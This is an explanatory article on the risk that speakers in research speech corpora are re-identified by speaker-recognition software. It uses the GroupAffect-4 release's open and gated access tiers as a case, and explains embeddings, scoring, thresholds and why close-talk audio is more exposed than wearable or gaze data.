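# Voice re-identification risk in research speech corpora, and the access tiers used to manage it

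## What a speech corpus releases and what re-identification means

A speech corpus is a collection of voice recordings that researchers assemble to study how people talk or to build speech software. Projects that share a corpus usually replace the speakers' names with codes. Re-identification means connecting a record that carries no name to the person it came from. This can happen with a speech corpus because the recordings still contain the speakers' voices, and speaker recognition software can compare a coded recording with recordings of named people and pick out the likely match. The custodian of a corpus, the team or institution that holds the recordings and decides who gets them, has to weigh this risk against what other researchers could learn from the data.

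Custodians have few documented examples to follow. In *TEDI*, Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues (2025) reviewed the documentation of 114 datasets that contain human voices and found that only a few covered consent or privacy. The other projects may still have considered these issues without documenting them. GroupAffect-4 is one project that did document its choices. It is a set of recorded group meetings that a team around the Danish hearing-technology company GN Group released in May 2026.

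### GroupAffect-4 and its two tiers

In *GroupAffect-4*, Seikavandi, Modica and colleagues (2026) released data on 40 people in ten groups of four. To study emotion in groups, they needed several signals from each person at the same moment, so every participant wore a wrist sensor that measured pulse, skin conductance, skin temperature and movement, along with eye-tracking glasses and a lapel microphone.

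A session lasted about 70 minutes. The group chatted for five minutes and then worked through four tasks. They chose between fictional job candidates, with each member holding different evidence. They negotiated the topic and format of a company workshop from positions the researchers had privately assigned. They planned a social event for the company, and finally they played a game in which each person privately decided how many of ten imaginary tokens to put into a shared fund. Participants gave mood ratings on tablets during the session. After the tasks, they rated how dominant the others had seemed and, for two of the tasks, how much they trusted them. Everyone had filled in a personality questionnaire beforehand.

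The team recruited participants through staff networks at the company and postings at an affiliated university. Most participants were strangers to each other, with 62% of familiarity ratings at the lowest point of the scale, "never met". All participants gave written consent on terms the company's legal department had reviewed.

The *GroupAffect-4* release has two tiers. The open tier is under CC BY 4.0, a licence that lets anyone reuse the files if they credit the source. It holds the wrist and eye-tracking data, questionnaire answers, task outcomes and tables of derived features (measurements computed from the audio, such as pitch, loudness and share of time spent speaking). The release record on Zenodo, a public research repository, also lists transcripts as open, with the timing of each word. The second tier is the raw audio, stored in ten archives, one per session, which take up about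 23 of the release's 30 gigabytes. Researchers request access to the audio, and the team replies by email within five business days. Recipients are bound by a data use agreement, a contract that bans speaker identification, voice cloning, redistribution and non-research use. Room video is in neither tier because the team is still checking its quality.

Seikavandi and colleagues give voice re-identification as the reason for the gate and describe it in their datasheet as a realistic risk. They cite earlier research for this and report no matching test on their own 40 voices, so the decision rests on what speaker recognition software can do in general. That is a defensible basis for a small team, but it does not estimate the risk for these speakers, and it leaves the open tier, including the transcripts, unexamined.

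### What counts as re-identification

GroupAffect-4 recorded both close-talk and far-field audio. Close-talk audio comes from a microphone that the speaker wears or holds a few centimetres to tens of centimetres from the mouth, usually with one channel per person. Far-field audio comes from across the room, with echo, noise and everybody's voices mixed in. In the companion protocol, *AffectAI-Capture*, Seikavandi, Modica and colleagues (2026) planned for four close-talk microphones and one for the room. They tested the close-talk microphones with two dummy heads. One played noise or speech while the other wore the microphone at each seat in turn, and the team checked that the microphone picked up little of the sound. Researchers want this separation because it makes transcription and turn-taking analysis easier, but it also means that anyone who receives the files gets them already sorted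 by person.

Those files carry the seat codes P1 to P4. The team calls the codes anonymous and keeps the list that ties seats to people out of the release. "Pseudonymised" is more accurate for the audio. Data are pseudonymised when codes have replaced names but someone could still identify the person by other means, such as their voice, and anonymous only when nobody reasonably could. Other custodians use the stricter vocabulary. For example, *ConfLab*, a dataset of people mingling that a group at Delft University of Technology recorded with video and wearable sensors, requires a signed licence agreement, and the stated reason is that the data are pseudonymised.

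To identify speakers in a released corpus (the unknown set), an attacker needs a collection of recordings of named people (the known set). *Reidentification of Participants in Shared Clinical Data Sets* (Wiepert, Malin and colleagues, 2024) uses these terms and adds an overlap set for speakers who appear in both. Only speakers in the overlap can be correctly identified. For anyone else in the corpus, the software returns either no match or the wrong name. Other work uses different terms for the two sets: *A Large-Scale Per-Speaker Analysis of Re-identification Risk in Speech Anonymization* (2026) has enrolment and trial utterances, *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective* (2026) has reference and target speakers, and *Anonymizing Speech* (2023) has compromised and vulnerable speech. In nearly all of this work, the software reduces each recording to a speaker embedding, a list of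 numbers that is close to the lists from other recordings of the same voice.

Linking two recordings re-identifies a speaker only when one of the recordings belongs to a known person. In the basic test in *Anonymizing Speech*, the attacker receives two unnamed samples and must decide whether the same person spoke both. Custodians should still care about links between unnamed recordings, because someone who took part in two coded studies can end up with one merged record, which contains more clues to their name than either original record.

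Singling out means isolating exactly one person's record in a dataset, with or without learning the person's name. If a corpus has only one left-handed speaker over sixty, the released participant table singles out that speaker. *Evaluating the risk of patient re-identification from adverse drug event reports* describes how an attacker can then identify the person. The attacker takes a record with a unique combination of values, looks for the same combination in a public register that includes names, such as obituaries or a land registry, and accepts the match if exactly one entry fits. If two or more entries fit, the attacker can only guess. With close-talk audio, an attacker can skip the first half of this procedure because each channel already isolates one person.

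### Three attackers

The size of the risk depends on who attempts re-identification and what resources they have. Most of the common attacker types named in the literature on health data also apply to speech.

In that literature, a marketer is an attacker who tries to name as many people as possible and does not care which ones. Wiepert and colleagues model this attacker for voice as a data recipient who gathers recordings of many known speakers, perhaps from YouTube, and compares every released speaker with them. They chose the marketer because it gives an accepted baseline. *Utility-driven assessment of anonymized data via clustering* defines the corresponding risk as the average share of records that the attacker would name correctly after trying them all. Wrong names are a bigger problem for this attacker than missed people, because they make the correct names harder to pick out, so a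 sensible marketer accepts only the closest matches.

An attacker looking for one particular person has much less work, because the known set shrinks to a single voice and a corpus of 40 speakers takes only 40 comparisons. How far the attacker can trust the closest match depends heavily on what they know beforehand. If the person is certainly in the corpus, the closest voice is probably theirs. If the person may not be there, the closest voice could belong to a stranger who sounds similar, and the attacker has to judge whether the match is close enough. *Utility-driven assessment of anonymized data via clustering* calls the risk in the first situation prosecutor risk and in the second journalist risk. *Caught you*, which deals with genetic data, instead separates the two by aim, with the prosecutor after a specific target and the journalist after a particular record. A custodian who reads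 a published risk figure should therefore check which definition it uses. For GroupAffect-4, the pessimistic assumption that the attacker knows the person is in the corpus seems right, since a company that recruits through its own staff networks will have employees who know which colleagues took part.

An acquaintance can re-identify a speaker without software or a set of recordings from known speakers. *De-identification Methods for Open Health Data* describes a "nosey neighbor", who could also be a coworker, relative or ex-spouse, and who recognises a record from ordinary background knowledge. It cites a case in which someone re-identified a neighbour in a hospital prescription database. With audio, the acquaintance relies on remembering a voice. *A model for person perception from familiar and unfamiliar voices* reviews studies in which listeners recognised people they knew by voice alone.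 Accuracy varied with the voice and the listener. Longer recordings improved recognition of famous voices, while disguise and filtering generally reduced accuracy. A corpus of long, clear, unaltered recordings therefore gives listeners close to ideal conditions, and a risk estimate that counts only software matches omits this attacker. In a group study, replacing names with codes also can't hide a speaker's identity from the other participants, who remember who sat where.

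*Caught you* mentions curiosity and money as motives, and lists police, secret services, insurers and employment offices among those who might want to identify people in genetic data, along with adoptees and donor-conceived children searching for relatives. Not all of these have a counterpart in speech research, but employers and police plausibly do. *Proposal of a procedure to stratify the reidentification risk of medical data* surveys recent work, some of which grades risk by the attacker's motive and the possible damage, and some of which considers whether the recipient is trusted and has signed an agreement. Signing limits recipients to people who have given their own name and have something to lose, though it does not change what the software can do.

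### What a match can reveal

In a corpus with several kinds of data, each participant's code links their voice to the rest of their data. Anyone who identifies the speaker on one channel of GroupAffect-4 also learns that person's personality scores, pulse and token contributions. The harm depends on what the corpus recorded, and in some corpora inclusion alone is sensitive.

Clinical speech is the clearest example of what re-identification can reveal. Wiepert and colleagues worked with recordings of 941 speakers from speech assessments at the Mayo Clinic, many of whom had disorders that neurological disease can cause. Naming a speaker in such a collection discloses that the person was assessed, and often what the assessment found. A corpus of healthy volunteers also poses some risk because, as Hutiri and colleagues point out, a voice can carry signs of health and emotional state.

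Older telephone corpora mainly expose speakers' opinions. *A Data Perspective on Ethical Challenges in Voice Biometrics Research* (Leschanowsky, Rusti and colleagues, 2025) examines Switchboard and Mixer, two families of recorded conversations that speaker recognition researchers relied on for years. The collectors had passed an ethics review, stored names and contact details separately from the recordings, and asked callers not to share personal information. But they also gave callers topics such as politics, religion, smoking bans and the minimum wage, and one series of interviews covered family and personal history. Leschanowsky and colleagues know of no effort to remove personal details from the calls, and they judge that both corpora would be considered a significant privacy risk today.

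Recordings made at work also reveal how a person behaves in front of colleagues. The custodian of *Supplementary data files for the PhD thesis "Dancing the Vibe"*, a study of group mood in work settings, removed the names of people and organisations from interview transcripts but still restricted access. This was because participants had talked about themselves, their colleagues and company dynamics, and because the consent form had promised that access would be restricted. GroupAffect-4 is less sensitive because it uses invented candidates and imaginary money, but if a speaker were identified, a manager could still hear how that employee negotiates, gives way or talks over others. The GroupAffect-4 datasheet rules out surveillance and personnel evaluation, which suggests that the team anticipated this use.

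An identified recording can also be used to make a voice clone, a synthetic voice that imitates a real one. Leschanowsky and colleagues describe an Australian journalist who cloned their own voice from four minutes of audio and used it to get into their own government accounts. Each GroupAffect-4 session had 30 minutes of scheduled talk, counting the opening chat, the negotiation and the three discussions. If four people split that time evenly, each would leave about seven minutes of close-talk speech, less the pauses. Anyone with the files could clone an unnamed voice, but a name makes the clone useful for fraud because the attacker then knows which bank, employer or relative to call.

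To limit these harms, a custodian has to make a series of decisions, each depending on the one before. The custodian first judges how well software could match the recordings, given the microphones used, and estimates how many speakers an attacker could name. The next step is to estimate how many more the attacker could name using the transcripts, dates and participant tables, and to decide whether researchers could use features or altered voices instead of the original audio. The custodian then establishes what the law and the consent forms allow, assigns each part of the corpus to an access tier, and writes a data use agreement that somebody will enforce.

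## How speaker embeddings match two recordings

Speaker recognition software compares recordings in two stages. A neural network turns each recording into a speaker embedding, and a short formula then scores how similar two embeddings are. The network needs to process each recording only once, so an attacker with embeddings for 40 released speakers and 100,000 named ones can make all four million comparisons with simple arithmetic.

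### From sound wave to embedding

ECAPA-TDNN is one such network. Desplanques, Thienpondt and Demuynck (2020) described its full design in *ECAPA-TDNN*, and anyone can download a trained copy. Wiepert and colleagues used one for their Mayo Clinic experiment.

A digital speech recording is a list of sound-pressure values, typically 16,000 per second. The software cuts the list into overlapping 25-millisecond windows, starting a new one every 10 milliseconds, and describes each window with 80 numbers. These numbers, called short-time spectral features, record how the sound's energy is spread across frequencies, with finer detail at low frequencies, roughly as in human hearing. The software then subtracts each feature's average over the clip, which removes some of the microphone's constant effect on the sound. Three seconds of speech becomes a table of about 300 rows and 80 columns.

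The layers of the network combine each row with its neighbours and rescale the result according to properties of the whole clip. Their output is a new table, again with one row per window. Because a longer clip still gives a longer table, the next step, pooling, collapses the rows into averages. For each column $c$, ECAPA-TDNN computes a weighted mean and a weighted standard deviation over the windows $t$:

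$$\mu_c = \sum_t \alpha_{t,c}\,h_{t,c} \qquad \sigma_c = \sqrt{\sum_t \alpha_{t,c}\,h_{t,c}^2 - \mu_c^2}$$

Here $h_{t,c}$ is the table entry, and the weights $\alpha_{t,c}$ add up to one over the clip. Each column has its own weights, so one column can draw mainly on vowels and another on consonants. A last layer condenses the means and standard deviations into the embedding, which is 192 numbers however long the clip is.

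### Why the network separates voices it has never heard

Desplanques and colleagues trained the network to identify the speaker in two-second clips from 5,994 people in VoxCeleb2, a collection of celebrity interviews from YouTube. For training, they gave it a temporary final layer with one output per person. They also made six altered copies of each recording by adding noise or echo, changing the tempo or compressing the audio, so that the network could not rely on details that disappear when recording conditions change. After training, the attacker needs only the 192 numbers that feed into the final layer.

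Those numbers are useful for speakers the network wasn't trained on because it has far fewer numbers than training speakers to tell apart. It can't reserve one number for each person, so it has to describe everyone by traits that vary across voices in general, and a new voice can be placed on the same scales. This isn't guaranteed to work for every voice, but the standard tests check it directly by using new speakers. The VoxCeleb training and test sets have no speakers in common, according to *Short-Segment Speaker Verification with Pre-trained Models and Multi-Resolution Encoder* (2025).

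The training objective also affects how closely clips of the same speaker match. Ordinary training rewards the network for ranking the right speaker first, even if that speaker's clips end up scattered. Newer systems add a margin. During training, each speaker has a reference direction, and the software treats the angle between a clip and its own speaker's direction as wider than it is, by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) in ECAPA-TDNN. To still rank the right speaker first, the network has to place clips of the same person closer together. Wang, Lee and Liu (2022) found, in *Scoring of Large-Margin Embeddings for Speaker Verification*, that in an older network without a margin, clips of one speaker varied more than speakers differed from one another on most of the dimensions. With the margin, the differences between speakers were larger on every dimension.

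Developers now train on many more voices. Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026), in *ReDimNet2+*, used 63,934 speakers from seven public collections, and *TidyVoice* (2026) starts from networks trained on more than 117,000. Borodin and colleagues found that training on more speakers generally reduced errors, though less consistently on the harder tests. They concluded that the kind of data matters as well as the amount.

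### What an embedding records besides timbre

Speaker embeddings capture timbre, the quality that makes two voices sound different at the same pitch and loudness. Timbre depends largely on the shape of the throat and mouth. Embeddings also capture rhythm, accent and speaking style.

In a 2025 symposium paper, *The influence of non-timbral cues in voice anonymisation and evaluation*, Bakari, Le Blouch and colleagues showed how much these other cues reveal. They used voice conversion software to replace the voice in more than a million VoxCeleb clips with one picked at random from 99 others, while keeping the timing of the original speech. They then trained networks on the converted clips to identify the original speakers, so the networks had to rely mostly on what the conversion had left intact. On unaltered speech, these networks had error rates of 7.8% and 15.0%, depending on the design,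 compared with 50% for guessing. The same designs trained on unconverted speech had error rates of 0.3% to 0.4%.

Speaker embeddings match recordings mostly by timbre, but the other features of a voice are enough to narrow down who is speaking. Bakari and colleagues caution that some of the original timbre may have survived the voice conversion, and they could not say how much rhythm, accent or style each contributed. Even so, a custodian should not assume that disguising the sound of a voice conceals the speaker's identity.

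The embedding also contains traces of the microphone, the room and the file compression, which engineers call the channel. These traces usually make the attacker's job harder, because the known recordings tend to come from different equipment. Borodin and colleagues note that recordings of one speaker over different channels can form separate clusters, but training can reduce the problem. They put test clips through 26 kinds of filtering, noise and compression and scored the results together, and their training cut the error rate from 7.2% to 2.0%. The channel can also mislead an attacker by making two strangers recorded with the same equipment look more alike than they should.

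### Scoring a pair of embeddings

The simplest score is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings $a$ and $b$:

$$s(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The numerator is found by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the products, and the denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths. The score is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

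Suppose embeddings had three numbers instead of 192. An attacker holds a recording of a named person with embedding K = (2, 1, 2), and a corpus contains two coded clips with embeddings X = (2, 2, 1) and Y = (1, −2, 2). All three vectors have length 3. Multiplying the matching numbers in K and X and adding the products gives 4 + 2 + 2 = 8. Dividing by the product of the two lengths, 9, gives a cosine of 8/9. The same calculation for K and Y gives 4/9. The attacker accepts a pair as the same person if its cosine reaches a chosen threshold.

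| Pair | Cosine | Threshold 0.4 | Threshold 0.6 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K and X | 0.89 | accept | accept | reject |
| K and Y | 0.44 | accept | reject | reject |
| X and Y | 0.00 | reject | reject | reject |

At a threshold of 0.4, the attacker gives both clips the same name, even though they do not resemble each other at all. At 0.6, only X gets the name. At 0.9, neither does, and if the named person recorded X, the attacker has missed a true match.

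The main alternative is probabilistic linear discriminant analysis (PLDA), which takes into account how much voices normally vary. In the version that Sholokhov, Kinnunen and colleagues (2020), in *Extrapolating False Alarm Rates in Automatic Speaker Verification*, set out, the embedding of speaker $i$ in recording $j$ is a sum of three parts:

$$\phi_{ij} = b + y_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

The average over all speakers is $b$, the speaker's own offset from it is $y_i$, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is whatever differs between recordings of the same speaker, such as mood or microphone. Both offsets follow normal distributions, and the software estimates their spread from recordings with known speakers. The score is a log-likelihood ratio:

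$$\mathrm{LLR} = \log \frac{p(\phi_1,\phi_2 \mid \text{same speaker})}{p(\phi_1,\phi_2 \mid \text{different speakers})}$$

A positive value means that the two embeddings are more probable if one person made both recordings. The ratio has an exact solution, with coefficients that *Back-ends Selection for Deep Speaker Embeddings* (2022) writes out. After rescaling so that the dimensions are independent and recordings of one speaker have a variance of 1 on each, a dimension on which speakers differ with variance $\psi$ contributes

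$$\frac{1}{2}\log\frac{(\psi+1)^2}{2\psi+1} + \frac{\psi}{2\psi+1}\left[u_1u_2 - \frac{\psi\,(u_1^2+u_2^2)}{2(\psi+1)}\right]$$

where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the two recordings' distances from the average. Take $\psi = 4$. If both recordings sit exactly at the average, this dimension makes "same speaker" about 1.7 times as likely as "different speakers". If both sit at 4, far from the average, the factor is 6.9. PLDA thus treats a shared unusual trait as stronger evidence than a shared ordinary one, which also suggests that people with unusual voices are easier to identify with confidence.

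Cosine and PLDA scores are closely related. *Baselines and Protocols for Household Speaker Recognition* (2022) shows that if the spread is the same on every dimension and all embeddings have the same length, the PLDA score is the cosine score shifted and rescaled. Which one works better depends on the network. On VoxCeleb, Wang and colleagues found that PLDA more than halved the error rate of an older network, from 6.9% to 3.2%. With ECAPA-TDNN, standard PLDA raised the error rate from 1.3% to 1.9%, because margin training had already removed most of the variation that PLDA corrects for, though a simplified PLDA did slightly better than cosine. An attacker with a modern network therefore loses little accuracy by using cosine, which needs no training data of its own.

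### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

Scores for same-speaker and different-speaker pairs overlap, so every threshold produces some errors. A false acceptance is a different-speaker pair that scores above the threshold, and a false rejection is a same-speaker pair that scores below it. Raising the threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. The equal error rate (EER) is the value of both error rates at the threshold where they are equal. It is useful for comparing systems because it doesn't require agreeing on a threshold first.

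An attacker has no reason to use the EER threshold, which treats the two errors as equally bad. The detection cost function lets the user weigh them differently:

$$\mathrm{DCF} = C_{FR}\,P_{FR}\,\pi + C_{FA}\,P_{FA}\,(1-\pi)$$

$P_{FR}$ and $P_{FA}$ are the rates of false rejection and false acceptance, and $C_{FR}$ and $C_{FA}$ are their costs. The prior $\pi$ is the share of compared pairs that the user expects to be true matches. The best threshold gives the lowest DCF.

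Wiepert and colleagues tried two settings. Their software's default sets the costs of a false acceptance and a false rejection both to 1, and the prior probability of a match to 0.01. With those values, a false acceptance rate of about 1% is penalized as heavily as missing every true match. Their strict setting raises the cost of a false acceptance to 10, lowers the cost of a false rejection to 0.1 and sets the prior to 0.001. With these values, a false acceptance rate of one in 100,000 is penalized as heavily as missing every true match.

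If all 40 released speakers from the start of this section are among the 100,000 named ones, only 40 of the four million possible pairs are true matches. A system with an EER of 1%, used at its EER threshold, would find nearly all of them, along with about 40,000 false matches. The attacker would then have about a thousand candidate names for each speaker. To get fewer than ten false matches in total, the attacker needs a false acceptance rate below one in 400,000.

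A stricter threshold also misses more true matches. Koutsianos, Mošner and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity-Inducing Divergence Losses for Biometric Verification*, measured this effect on VoxCeleb1-H, a test that pairs different speakers of the same gender and nationality. With one false acceptance per 1,000 comparisons, their systems accepted 85% to 88% of the true matches. With one per 10,000, they accepted 71% to 75%. In the example, the stricter threshold would give about 29 correct names and 400 wrong ones. A more varied group of speakers would be somewhat easier to search than this test suggests, since many would differ in gender or accent, but a stricter threshold would still miss more true matches.

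### Picking the closest voice

The attacker can also skip the threshold and keep only the best match for each released speaker, which leaves at most 40 names to check. Linkability measures how often that succeeds. As *A Large-Scale Per-Speaker Analysis of Re-identification Risk in Speech Anonymization* defines it, for a released recording of speaker $i$ and a pool of $N$ known speakers that includes $i$, it is

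$$\Pr\left\{ s\!\left(x^{(i)}_{\text{test}}, x^{(i)}_{\text{enroll}}\right) > \max_{j \neq i}\, s\!\left(x^{(i)}_{\text{test}}, x^{(j)}_{\text{enroll}}\right) \right\}$$

For a correct match, the true speaker's score must exceed every other score in the pool. Random guessing in a pool of $N$ speakers would succeed with probability $1/N$. A linkability figure means little without its pool size, because each additional person is another chance for someone to outscore the true speaker.

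*The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (2026), a report on a competition for software that disguises voices, explains why researchers wanted this measure. Under European data protection guidance, the question is whether someone can link records or single a person out, and the EER measures neither. For disguised voices, measures based on linkability and singling out showed more remaining risk than the EER did. The EER can also miss ranking problems. Borodin and colleagues point out that in a large collection, a few "universal" embeddings can appear near the top of many people's lists. Before they corrected the rankings, their best network, which had an EER below 1% on VoxCeleb1, filled the top of its result lists with the right speaker only 74% of the time on a harder collection.

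Linkability assumes the true speaker is in the pool. An attacker who can't be sure of that needs a threshold as well as a ranking. To model how often a stranger would pass the threshold, Sholokhov and colleagues found each target speaker's closest match in a crowd of strangers of a given size. At a threshold that a random stranger passes about 1% of the time, they estimated that the closest of 100,000 strangers might pass about 50% of the time. They extrapolated this estimate from 1,000 strangers. Their system had an EER of 3.6%, so current systems should do better.

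### How accurate current systems are

Most published error rates come from VoxCeleb1, another set of celebrity interviews. It has three lists of test pairs: the original list (O) with 40 speakers, an extended one (E) with 1,251, and the hard one (H) described above. *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs* (2026) reports an EER of 8.8% on the original list for the i-vector, a statistical method that was standard before neural networks, combined with PLDA. By 2020, ECAPA-TDNN had an EER below 1% on that list.

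The lowest error rates among recent systems come from Li, Cheng and Li (2025), in *Enhancing Speaker Verification with w2v-BERT 2.0 and Knowledge Distillation guided Structured Pruning*. They took a large network already trained on 4.5 million hours of unlabelled speech in 143 languages and trained it further to recognise speakers. A version about 80% smaller was nearly as accurate. They released the code and models. *Kiwano* (2026) describes a free toolkit with error rates only slightly higher, and *FineSpeaker* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a network designed for very short clips.

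| System | O | E | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desplanques and colleagues, 2020 | 0.87% | 1.12% | 2.12% |
| Li and colleagues, 2025 | 0.12% | 0.27% | 0.55% |
| Borodin and colleagues, 2026 (four-second clips) | 0.35% | 0.52% | 1.06% |
| *Kiwano*, 2026 | 0.46% | 0.64% | 1.13% |
| Yin and colleagues, 2026 | 0.67% | 0.86% | 1.63% |

Error rates are much higher on other material. On CN-Celeb, which contains Chinese speech from many genres, Li and colleagues had an EER of 4.7% even after training on the same collection. A smaller network in *Revisiting Label-Free Speaker Embedding Enhancement with vMF Profile Likelihood* (2026) had an EER of about 14% on CN-Celeb and between 5% and 6% on VOiCES, a test with speech recorded in noisy, echoing rooms. A research corpus could fall anywhere in this range, depending on how closely its recordings resemble the attacker's. Without a test on the actual speakers,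 a custodian would be wise to plan for error rates at the low end, because attackers can choose their software after the release and networks keep improving.

### Longer speech and averaged clips

Very short clips are hard to match because the embedding then depends heavily on which sounds the speaker happened to make. Yin and colleagues tested several networks on clips of different lengths from the original VoxCeleb1 list:

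| Network | 0.5 s | 1 s | 2 s | Full clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECAPA-TDNN | 18.6% | 7.4% | 2.9% | 0.98% |
| FineSpeaker | 9.1% | 3.8% | 1.7% | 0.67% |

Error rates depend on the system. In *Beyond Short Segments* (2026), the baseline's error rate rose from 2.4% at three seconds of speech to 18.4% at one second, and a method designed for short clips cut the latter to 8.3%. With either system, short clips lose most of their protection against matching once they reach a few seconds, and a participant in GroupAffect-4 speaks for roughly seven minutes.

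An attacker with several clips of one person can also average the clips' embeddings. In the PLDA model, the speaker's offset $y_i$ is the same in every clip while $\varepsilon_{ij}$ changes, so averaging $n$ independent clips keeps the offset and divides the variance of $\varepsilon_{ij}$ by $n$. Clips from one session share a microphone and the speaker's mood, so the real gain is smaller, though it can still be large. *A Large-Scale Per-Speaker Analysis of Re-identification Risk in Speech Anonymization* reports tests on nearly 5,000 speakers with software-altered voices. Most speakers had a linkability close to 0 with a single utterance of about five seconds, and most reached 1 with five utterances.

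Cutting a corpus into short clips protects speakers only if recipients can't tell which clips come from the same person. Close-talk recordings usually come with one file per person, so an attacker can average the embeddings of everything that person said.

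## Why close-talk audio is more exposed than other signals

GroupAffect-4 restricts access to its voice recordings but lets anyone download the pulse, skin and gaze recordings from the same sessions. This split makes sense only if a voice is easier to trace to a name than the other signals, which it usually is. Sound quality is part of the reason, but the large supply of named voice recordings probably matters more.

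### Distance, echo and noise

A microphone picks up speech by more than one route. The direct sound travels straight from the mouth, and echo arrives a little later, after bouncing off walls and furniture. Noise from ventilation, traffic or other people adds to both. When a microphone moves from distance $d_1$ to distance $d_2$, the direct sound weakens by about

$$20\log_{10}\frac{d_2}{d_1}\ \text{decibels}$$

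while echo and noise stay at roughly the same level across the room. A lapel microphone 20 centimetres from the mouth therefore receives direct sound 20 decibels stronger than a microphone two metres away, which is a hundred times the power.

Echoes also blur speech in time. They can last several hundred milliseconds in an ordinary room, so each of the software's 25-millisecond windows contains remnants of earlier sounds. The software's correction for the microphone can't remove echoes that outlast the window.

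For *HI-MIA*, Qin, Bu and Li (2019) recorded 340 people saying a short wake-up phrase, with one microphone 25 centimetres away and others at one, three and five metres. Their tests mixed speech from the three far distances, so they give no error rate for each. One of their systems had an equal error rate (EER) of 3.9% with a reference recording from one metre away and 5.4% with a close-talk reference, because the cleaner recording resembled the far-field test speech less. Adding simulated echo and the test recording's background noise to the close-talk reference lowered the rate to 4.6%.

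An attacker's reference recordings will often be podcasts or interviews, which people tend to record with a microphone close by. Released close-talk audio resembles these recordings and far-field audio does not, though Qin and colleagues' simulation shows that an attacker can make up part of the difference.

Early far-field collections were small. The Far-Field Speaker Verification Challenge of 2020 had 120 speakers for training and 35 for development, according to *Adaptive Data Augmentation with NaturalSpeech3 for Far-field Speaker Verification* (2025). In *OpenSVBench*, Shangguan, Xu and Wang (2026) ran 18 publicly available systems on 26 sets of test pairs. Four of the sets deal with distance, including one from the challenge's 2022 edition and two from recorded group conversations. The systems' average equal error rate on distance was between 15.5% and 17.6%. On VoxCeleb's celebrity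 interviews, 14 of the same systems averaged 2.2%. Those 14 were trained on VoxCeleb speech, and the collections also differ in language and noise, so distance explains only part of the gap.

Close-talk audio doesn't remove every mismatch between recordings. A change of recording device raised error rates about as much as distance did, and the average error rate was highest, at 27.4%, when the two recordings came from different genres of speech. Someone comparing a colleague's podcast with a negotiation in a meeting room would face some of that difficulty even with an excellent microphone.

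Audio compression seems to offer little protection. In *InterBias-SV* (2026), 12 systems had a mean EER of 24.6% both on clean speech and after AAC, aptX or SBC coding, formats common in online media and wireless headsets. The paper labels these tests as matched, which suggests that both recordings in a pair went through the same coding. An attacker might have more difficulty if the two recordings were coded differently.

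If a custodian released only the room microphone's recording, researchers would get less accurate transcripts. *FFASR* (2026) tested 15 speech recognition systems on simulated rooms and found that they got 4.4% of words wrong close to the microphone and 41.3% wrong at a distance with heavy noise.

### One channel per person

In a room recording, an attacker has to work out who is speaking before pooling anyone's speech. Software can do this, but people interrupt and talk over each other, and the mixed passages are harder to match. Shangguan and colleagues sorted the test pairs from two conversation corpora by how much the speakers overlapped:

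| Corpus | Light overlap | Medium overlap | Heavy overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AliMeeting | 4.8% | 7.9% | 17.6% |
| CHiME-6 | 14.8% | 15.6% | 30.0% |

The figures are equal error rates (EERs) averaged over the 18 systems. Cutting a conversation into turns also produces many short fragments, which are hard to match to a speaker on their own.

When a close-talk channel has little leakage from other speakers, the attacker can skip most of this work and average the channel's embeddings straight away. The benefit depends on how much the person talks. Seikavandi and colleagues flagged two participants for saying very little, and those two are probably harder to match than the others.

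Outside a controlled room, a worn microphone also records people who are not in the study. In *VoxCare* (Feng, Avramidis and colleagues, 2026), 255 hospital workers wore small audio recorders during a ten-week study. The recorders kept only acoustic measurements, for 20 seconds of every minute. The team needed a neural network to separate the wearer's speech from other people's, but they could not collect raw audio in the hospital to train it, so they used recordings from meetings and smart glasses.

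A corpus that keeps the sound would also contain those other voices. Some could belong to patients or visitors who never signed a consent form, and speaker recognition works on them the same way. Giving the wearer a code name doesn't protect these people, so a custodian should check worn channels for outside voices before releasing any.

### How well other signals identify people

Laboratory tests show that many body signals differ enough to tell people apart. *Does deidentification of data from wearable devices give us a false sense of security?* (Chikwetu, Miao and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 72 studies that identified people from wearable sensors. The studies typically identified the right person 86% to 100% of the time, using between one second and five minutes of data.

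Most of these studies identified people from a small group, however. According to the review's preprint, studies averaged 15 people for the electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical signal, 20 for the electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, and 34 for walking. In the largest ECG study, 33 people wore sensor clothing for six weeks of ordinary life, and ten heartbeats identified the right person 96% of the time. Guessing would have succeeded 3% of the time, so the signal is clearly distinctive, but 33 people are too few to show how well it would work across a city. Four studies of other groups, with 206 to 421 people, had similar success rates.

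An attacker also has to recognise when a person is missing from the known set. Wang, Khatibi and colleagues (2025), in *Linkage Attacks Expose Identity Risks in Public ECG Data Sharing*, included this step in a test with just over 100 people. Their software was right 85% of the time, but it wrongly named 15.6% of the people who were not in the known set. The attacker's recordings came from the same public collections as the targets, so the result doesn't show how well a smartwatch ECG would match one from a hospital.

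Researchers have tested gaze under more varied conditions. *Establishing a Baseline for Gaze-driven Authentication Performance in VR* (Lohr, Proulx and Komogortsev, 2024) used recordings of 9,202 people in virtual reality headsets. When people watched a jumping dot for 20 seconds, the estimated line of sight of one eye gave an equal error rate of 8.5%. The best system used data from both eyes and measurements that depend on each user's calibration. Its error rate was 0.04%, lower than the best published voice systems achieve on VoxCeleb.

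The same signal identified people much less accurately across devices. Aziz and Komogortsev (2024), in *Assessing the Privacy Risk of Cross-Platform Identity Linkage using Eye Movement Biometrics*, compared recordings of 21 people from three eye trackers. When both recordings came from the same laboratory tracker, a minute of data gave an EER of 2.9%. The EER rose to 35.0% when that tracker was matched to a VR headset and 44.8% when it was matched to a pair of eye-tracking glasses, where guessing gives 50%. The headset recordings were about two years apart from the others, so ageing may have contributed to that result. Ageing cannot explain the result for the glasses, which recorded the same minute of reading as the laboratory tracker, although from the other eye.

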